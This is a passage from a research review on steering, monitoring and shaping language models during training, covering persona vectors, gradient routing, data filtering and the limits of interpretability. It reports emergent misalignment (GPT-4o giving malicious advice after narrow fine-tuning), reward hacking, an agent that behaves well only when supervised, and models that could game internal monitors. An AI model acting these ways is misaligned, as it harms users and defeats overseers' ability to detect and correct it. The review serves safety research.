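For example, if the average reading along the sycophancy vector rises from 0.5 to 2.1, the model has moved 1.6 units. Barez and colleagues report that intended and unintended changes in personality both correlate strongly with this movement, so a developer can monitor it at checkpoints. Before training starts, she can also take the dot product of v with the activations that her training examples produce, and use high readings to identify datasets or single examples likely to induce the trait.

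To limit how much of a trait the model learns, Chen and colleagues add the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning. This sounds like the wrong way round, but a simplified example shows why it can work. Suppose the training examples fit best when the activation along v is 3, and the model starts at 0. If *a* is what the model produces itself and α is what the developer adds, the loss is

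(a + α − 3)²,

and training moves *a* towards 3 − α. After training, the developer stops adding the vector, so only *a* remains.

| Added during training (α) | Learned by the model (a) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

When α is 3, the added vector already supplies everything needed to fit the examples, so training doesn't need to change the weights. Subtracting the vector during training makes the weights compensate, which leaves the model with more of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning would.

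A real model has many more ways to fit its examples than this one. Like any difference in means, the vector may also carry unrelated traits, so adding it might stop the model from learning something useful, such as a friendly tone. The later layers also train on activations that include the vector, which is absent when the model is in use. Developers therefore have to test the finished model for lost abilities as well as for the trait. They also have to name the trait beforehand, because they can't extract a vector for a change they haven't anticipated.

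### Removing a concept while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning. With v again of length one, the later layers receive

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

In the example, ablating v makes the reading along it 0 whatever the model produces, so the loss is (0 − 3)² = 9 for every value of *a*. Changing *a* no longer reduces the loss, and training has to fit the examples with other features. Adding the vector works differently, because it supplies the trait during training and the model doesn't need to learn it.

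The aim is to change how the model generalises without changing its training data. If two rules fit the examples equally well, blocking the concept behind one should make the model learn the other. SHIFT's retraining step, which improved the classifier of professors and nurses, used the same idea.

The main risk is that the model also represents the concept in a second place. If researchers ablate a direction in a finished model, a copy elsewhere may or may not take over. If they ablate it during training, gradient descent strengthens whatever still lowers the loss, and the copy may be the easiest thing to strengthen.

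### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

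The team looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They trained an SAE on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer and ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. Of the SAE's 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning, then steered with each one. Ten stood out because turning one up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

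The strongest of the ten features is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. They propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them nasty. Strengthening a nasty one makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also makes the rest of that character's behaviour more probable.

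The steering results support this explanation because they work in both directions and across models fine-tuned on different subjects. They are weaker evidence of usable control, because the team set each feature to the strongest level at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and a 10% rate would be too high for a product. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. For example, turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas turning up a satire feature reduced its accuracy.

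#### Does the feature predict misalignment?

The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly because of how the team chose the feature. They had ranked features by their average increase in activation across nine of the misaligned models, although they say that one such model was enough to find the most relevant features. A model they trained to cheat on coding problems was a better test. It scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation but was more deceptive on other tests, and the feature was more active in it too.

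The team also fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when no misalignment showed up in the evaluation.

A developer who saw that rise would have good reason to inspect her training data. It is less clear that she would have predicted anything about her model, which was still behaving well on the evaluation. The experiment compared separate models, each trained on a different data mixture, so it doesn't show that the feature rises before bad behaviour appears within a single training run. The researchers also knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models in which the problem was obvious.

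Wang and colleagues also tried a search that ignored the misalignment prompts and compared activations on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100 features. A person reading that list might well have become suspicious, but checking which features cause the bad behaviour still required knowing what the behaviour was. The researchers describe this as a fairly easy case, because the fault was known, the fine-tuning was brief and a language model could easily grade the behaviour.

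Developers can also forecast bad behaviour without an SAE. Barez and colleagues describe a predictor of future reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its answers are scored. The predictor uses statistics from the training run, such as the diversity of the outputs and the uncertainty of the scoring model. It ranks cases correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### Does the repair need the feature?

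The OpenAI paper's most practical result is that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. Fine-tuning the model trained on insecure code on secure code, in 35 steps of four examples each, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5%.

Neither repair used the toxic persona feature, so a developer who noticed the problem in the model's answers could have fixed it the same way without taking the model apart. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health data had mostly suppressed the spread of the bad behaviour rather than the original fault. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps.

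### Deciding where a model learns

All these methods depend on finding a direction in a model that has organised itself without supervision. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead choose part of the network in advance and confine the learning of a given subject to it. In ordinary training, every example can update every weight that contributed to the prediction. Gradient routing replaces an activation *a* with

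m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as *a* but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals *a*, so the prediction doesn't change. But if the mask *m* is 0, the example can't update the weights through that activation, and if *m* is 1, it updates them as usual. The developer sets the masks according to what each piece of data is about.

In one test, the team trained a model with 303 million parameters and let the word "California" update only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The words that aligned best with that dimension afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the team had not restricted the updates from these words. Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

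Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread to related data. Once routing has created a useful feature in the chosen region, that feature also reduces the model's error on related examples that nobody labelled. With less error to correct, training is less likely to create the same feature elsewhere in the model.

#### Comparison with filtering

To remove a subject completely, the team add extra neurons, route the unwanted data to them during training and then delete them. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, where the unwanted subject was forests and trees. They compared it with three other methods:

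- training a new model without the labelled forest stories;
- RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on the unwanted subject;
- DEMix, which gives the unwanted stories their own MLPs and deletes these after training.

When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the model's knowledge of forests than any other method, including filtering. Filtering left the unlabelled stories in the training data, and the model learned about forests from them. When every story was labelled, filtering was the most robust method. Retraining on 64 forest stories undid most of RMU's effect, and gradient routing did no better than RMU once the team accounted for the general damage gradient routing had caused. That damage grew with the amount of data the team routed.

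The side effects were easier to see in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed 20 virology words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion did more harm outside virology. Brief fine-tuning on general text repaired most of the damage. The team then retrained the model on two virology texts, after which its loss was still 0.18 above the starting point on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. This effect is selective but modest, since a loss 0.18 higher means that the model typically gives the right word about 17% less probability than before.

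Gradient routing may be more useful where labels are scarce and the model can tell when it is being supervised. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond on a small grid and avoid a ghost. The reward could distinguish the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under supervision. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when supervised and to seek out nearby ghosts when unsupervised. With gradient routing, the two behaviours formed in separate modules, so the team could run the agent with only the diamond module. At 5% supervision, it did about as well as the other methods did at 30%. But the environment was tiny, and the method works only if the agent still behaves sensibly after losing a module.

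### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter training data without knowing anything about the model's parts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did not acquire the knowledge, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that they were ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as models with the best safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, which safeguards added after training did resist.

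Filtering whole documents wastes useful text, because a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. In both versions of their filter, the model doesn't learn to predict medical tokens. One version leaves those tokens in the text for the model to read, and the other replaces each of them with a placeholder.

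The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in subjects far from medicine did not fall. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology.

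Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU. To restore the largest models' normal performance on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many training tokens against token removal as against RMU, but only 1.5 times as many against document filtering.

Although they knew no medicine, the models with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that telling familiar material from unfamiliar is easy. Consistent with this, their filtered models were worse at telling apart two medical fields, neurology and infectious disease.

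#### How much did the SAE help?

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and Rathi and Radford got their first labels from a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They had language models describe the SAE's features and pick out the medical ones, of which there were 600. A token was labelled medical if at least two of these features were unusually strong on it, or if any of them was active on it and a neighbouring token was already labelled medical. Running a 9-billion-parameter model over all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to do the filtering.

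SAE features suit this task because they only have to detect medical text, whether or not they could make a model write about medicine. They also come from a different model than the one being trained.

Filtering also worked without the SAE. When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents instead, and each token took the label of its sentence or document, the filters were only slightly worse, although they improved less with scale. Small amounts of random labelling error made filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford could make up for a weak classifier by removing more of the data, but the model then also lost some of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Gradient routing would be worth its side effects mainly where even this fails because most of the harmful text is unlabelled.

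Removing data can also change what a model learns from the data that remains. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information sometimes made the model memorise more of other people's. Developers who filter training data should therefore test the model on more than the subject they removed.

### Changing the order of the data

A developer can also influence a model's internal structure without removing any training data. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks. Each prompt contained four strings of five tokens with their answers, then a fifth string without one. In each prompt, the answer was either always the first token of the string or always the last, and the model had to work out which from the examples.

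Some models saw equal amounts of both tasks throughout training. Others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an equal mixture. All 100 models with the uneven start learned to do both tasks on new strings, but only 22 of the 100 trained on an equal mixture throughout did. Most of the other 78 seem to have memorised their training examples.

The team then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task and continue with the other. Models trained on an even mixture also refused many prompts from the task they were supposed to keep, especially early in fine-tuning, while models with the uneven start rarely did. Ablating the second layer's attention before this fine-tuning showed a likely reason for the difference.

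| Accuracy after the ablation | Copy the first token | Copy the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture throughout | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Uneven mixture at first | 2.1% | 99.1% |

In the models with the uneven start, one task depended on this attention and the other hardly needed it. In the other models, both tasks used the same route, so training the model to refuse one also affected the other. Patching experiments on the fine-tuned models supported this by showing that the refusals used the same components that had done the original tasks.

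Bruijns and colleagues found something similar with invented profiles of people that had to follow rules such as "Bob is a builder". One group of models was trained on few rule-breaking profiles at first and many later, while another was trained on a constant share. After fine-tuning on correct profiles, both groups produced almost no violations when generating profiles freely. Prompts designed to trigger a particular rule still produced more violations in the models trained on a constant share. A developer who read only the models' ordinary output would have thought the two groups equally safe.

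In both experiments, the decomposition explained the result, but nobody needed it to apply the treatment. Developers using the method would have to know before pretraining which abilities they might later want to separate. Bruijns and colleagues say it is not yet clear how far the effect extends to large models, which learn a huge number of overlapping skills at once. They also note that attempts to improve training by ordering the data have often failed.

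### Correcting a run in progress

Filtering and ordering take place before training starts or follow a fixed schedule, so neither responds to what the model is learning. Barez and colleagues outline a procedure that would respond to it. Developers choose a quantity to monitor at checkpoints and set an acceptable range in advance. If the quantity leaves that range, they change the data or the training method, or resume from an earlier checkpoint. They then test whether the unwanted ability has gone and whether it comes back later in training.

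The quantity could be a benchmark score or an internal measure such as movement along a persona vector. Training a model directly to improve an internal measure may make the measure less informative, because the model can learn to change the reading without changing the behaviour it used to indicate.

Chen and colleagues have come closest to the full procedure, using persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning, flag data and limit what the model learned. But fine-tuning is a short stage at the end of a much longer training process. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, but no published system monitors and corrects a training run from end to end at scale.

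## Why might understanding the parts fail to control the whole?

Nobody has yet used a model's parts to monitor and correct a whole training run. This may only be because the methods are new, but some researchers think the problem is more fundamental. They argue that a network has too many equally good descriptions, that wrong descriptions can pass the usual tests, that the best description takes too long to find, or that a description of the parts is at the wrong level for controlling the whole.

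### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit as if it were the whole network, and they kept those that always gave the right answer.

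The researchers found 85 circuits. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when they swapped values between runs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 different placements.

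Larger networks had more explanations. The circuit search found a median of 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number.

Redundancy can cause this, since two copies of the same mechanism will each pass the circuit test alone. A test that also removed the circuit would expose the redundancy, so some of the 85 circuits may have passed only because the circuit test was lenient. But both algorithms also passed the stricter swapping test.

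XOR also has only four possible inputs (with a little noise added here), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. An explanation of a language model must fit far more inputs, but the model's size also leaves room for far more alternative explanations. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

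SAEs have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had good explanations, so a clear label doesn't show that another SAE would learn the same feature.

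The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it adds no information.

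To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. It split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger SAEs recombined features from smaller ones, but they also contained new features that improved a smaller SAE's reconstructions when added to it. Leask and colleagues therefore advise trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

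The best dictionary size depends on what a developer wants to control. A developer who wants a model to write more about blue things needs the small dictionary's "blue" feature, because turning up the larger dictionary's "blue square" feature would also add squares. If she wants to suppress blue squares but keep other blue things, the larger dictionary is better.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement between seeds is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most of the failures to reappear came from a smaller group of features that were found in almost no other run. Removing these unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features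 as stable ones to allow for their lower activity.

The unstable features also tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run. Different SAEs may be using different directions to describe the same region, just as different pairs of perpendicular axes can describe the same plane. If so, a developer could edit the whole region. But an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about rare prompts, and a feature that hardly ever matters could still be important on the prompts she is worried about.

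Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on more data makes its features more reproducible but not necessarily more useful. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. Only 2% of features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, and scores on RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one fact while preserving others, didn't rise steadily with more data. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions use the same features. The other studies cast doubt on that condition.

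Control doesn't seem to require that a network can be taken apart in only one way. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. Two descriptions of a network are equally good for control if they give the same predictions for every change a developer might make. If their predictions differ for some change, she can make that change and see which is right.

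Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features so they can check, for example, that it will never lie. But if one SAE has no feature for lying, an SAE trained with another seed might still have one.

### Changing the output by an unused route

Patching can change a model's output as expected without using the mechanism that normally produces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

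h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

Neuron 3 does the copying. Neuron 1 is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

A researcher now patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. She copies the reading along v from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. The readings are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds their difference along v, which raises neurons 1 and 2 by 2 each.

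| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as if v carried the number, although neuron 3 still holds 1. The difference between the runs came from the disconnected neuron and changed the output through the dormant one. If the researcher concluded that neurons 1 and 2 do the copying and deleted both, the output would stay the same.

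The construction needs one direction that differs between the prompts but can't affect the output, and another that could affect the output but doesn't normally differ between the prompts. MLPs have many directions of the first kind. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's 3,072 neurons write into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect-object task, where heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction in an MLP between these two groups of heads. Patching this direction cut the logit difference between the two names by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction reduced the cut to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream cut the difference by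 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. It still cut the difference by 127.5% without its disconnected part, so it seems to belong to the normal mechanism. Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, which may explain why ROME can write a fact into a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They apply the test to neuron 3 of the small network. When they remove the disconnected part of its direction, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the neuron that does the copying.

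This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Scaling the direction back to length one gives 5 again. But the mixed direction v also gives 5 after the same treatment, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that patching the MLP direction flipped GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit difference as a measure because several components often share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

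The small network never reaches the patched state (3, 2, 1) by itself, because its second neuron is otherwise always zero. In a real model, later layers may respond unpredictably to such a state, so this kind of edit needs more testing on new inputs than one that uses the normal route, even if the developer only wants a different output and doesn't care which route produces it.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

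Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for its steps in a network, such as the "carry" in 17 + 25. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, one of which should hold the carry. They replace that coordinate with its value from another sum, translate back and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm requires. Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, such as rotations.

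Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm that gives the same answers, so the test can't distinguish between those algorithms. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in the layer, so the input can be identified from them. Another is that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

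The addition example shows why this is enough. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the sum as 17 + 25 from the activation, compute that it involves a carry, and store this in a separate coordinate. If a researcher removes the carry from that coordinate, the map can translate the result into an activation that makes the network answer 32. The map has computed the carry, and the network may never have done so.

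Researchers trained nonlinear maps that scored 100% on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so they can't have contained an algorithm for the task.

Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but they may miss anything a model stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Their results suggest that a map's complexity is still informative, because the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as the language models trained. The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists, not that a map trained on some sums will work on others, so testing on new inputs remains a useful safeguard. Even a successful map of this kind would be of little use to a developer, because she would have to build most of the behaviour into it herself.

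### The cost of finding the best circuit

Even with a reliable test, finding the best circuit might take too long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether cleverer searches could avoid this explosion in multilayer perceptrons. They proved that several problems are intractable in the worst case, including:

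- finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's output;
- finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output;
- finding the smallest set whose patching changes it in a chosen way.

Intractable here means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Many of the problems stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

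These proofs cover every possible network, including ones designed to hide a difficult puzzle in their weights. Networks produced by ordinary training may be much easier, though nobody has proved this. A developer also rarely needs the smallest circuit. She can remove one head at a time, keep each removal that leaves the output unchanged, and stop when no further single removal works. For one prompt on GPT-2 small, this takes at most 10,440 runs. The resulting circuit may be larger than necessary, and two heads that back each other up can still mislead her, but the circuit may be good enough to guide an edit. Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest problems of this sort that can be solved efficiently.

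The hardness results are a bigger problem for guarantees. If a developer wants to prove that no small change to a network could switch on a dangerous behaviour, she can't rely on the typical case being easy.

### Parts that determine the whole

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon described nearly decomposable systems, which people can understand part by part because the links within each part are much stronger than those between parts. His example is a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature in the near future can therefore ignore the other rooms. Over a longer period, only the average temperature of each room matters.

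A transformer isn't obviously nearly decomposable, because every layer can read what all the earlier layers have added to the residual stream. Even in OpenAI's weight-sparse model, most of the string-closing circuit's connections led to other parts of the network. But near-decomposability is a matter of degree, and training can change it. Bruijns and colleagues reduced the overlap between the components used for two tasks just by changing the order of the training data.

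In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. Large collections of particles have properties, such as superconductivity, that require their own concepts and research to understand. The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a more precise version of this idea in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A property of a system is weakly emergent if the parts and their rules fully determine it, but people can work it out only by simulating the system.

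Bedau's examples include the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies at every step according to the state of its eight neighbours. One starting pattern of five cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and nobody could have predicted that number from the rules without running them. Another five-cell pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so if nothing gets in its way, we can work out where it will be after 400 steps without running any of them. The rules for single cells determine both outcomes, but only the glider has a short cut, which relies on knowing how the whole pattern moves.

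A language model's weights determine its output on every prompt. A developer can compute any one output by running the model, but she can't run every prompt to find out what an edit will do. She needs a shortcut for predicting the edit's effects, and knowing all the parts doesn't guarantee that one exists. Compact proofs are such a shortcut, but even for the network that picks the largest of four numbers, they became much weaker when researchers treated the parts separately.

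Weak emergence doesn't rule out control. The OpenAI team that retrained a misaligned model on secure code didn't have to calculate how each weight would change. People can often learn how a system responds to an intervention by trying it, if the response is regular enough.

### A neuroscientist's view of a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether standard methods for studying brains would reveal how a simple computer works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the 6502, a chip from the 1970s, down to its individual transistors. They ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, and then removed one transistor at a time.

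Some of the chip's transistors were essential for only one game. They belonged to parts that do basic operations such as addition, which the games happened to use differently, so a researcher who called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would have been wrong about what they do. Other methods from neuroscience also found real patterns in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

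The same mistake is easy to make with a circuit that researchers define by one task. The induction heads in the indirect-object circuit aren't dedicated to indirect objects, just as those transistors aren't dedicated to Donkey Kong. The parts of a complex system can still be useful for understanding it. Engineers understand the 6502 very well through its logic gates and registers, and can modify it. The methods that failed in the study had no way of finding those units. A trained network may be harder to understand than the chip because nobody designed it to have such units, though researchers can patch and retrain it in ways that neuroscientists can't apply to a brain.

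### What should interpretability research aim for?

These arguments have contributed to a dispute about the field's goals. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems like the weather or the brain, and that their workings may be impossible to compress into an explanation a person can follow. They point to years of work with few practical results and recommend starting with the patterns of activation that represent whole concepts, instead of with neurons and circuits.

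Top-down methods have not yet solved the problem of control either. Difference-in-means, a typical example, did far worse than prompting in AxBench. Persona vectors have done better as a way to monitor and limit changes during fine-tuning. Hendrycks and Hiscott's premise also supports a weaker conclusion than their title suggests, because a model with no short, complete explanation may still contain particular mechanisms worth knowing about.

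Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a different lesson from disappointing results. In their pragmatic programme, researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first and look inside the model when that helps. This keeps them from spending years on an explanation that nobody can use. But a method can do well on the stand-in task and fail on the real problem, especially if that problem involves models that don't exist yet.

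Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, argued later in 2025 that researchers should still aim for complete mechanistic understanding. He wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and expects deep understanding to carry over to new models better than a collection of useful techniques. Critics can object that his own sparse models are too inefficient to use, though he can reply that researchers may need to work on simple cases before they can handle difficult ones.

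By 2026, Barez and colleagues were treating the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations, which also include the study of training. Biderman and colleagues criticise both sides, at least implicitly. They object that most mechanistic work doesn't explain why a model's mechanisms developed, but are also wary of "opaque success", in which a method works and nobody knows why.

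The two programmes differ mainly over how long an explanation stays useful. If every new model needs a new explanation, Nanda's approach is the better choice, because simple methods take less work to repeat. Gao's approach becomes more attractive if the same mechanisms recur. The studies of checkpoints partly support both, since the general mechanisms often survived further training while the heads and neurons that carried them out changed.
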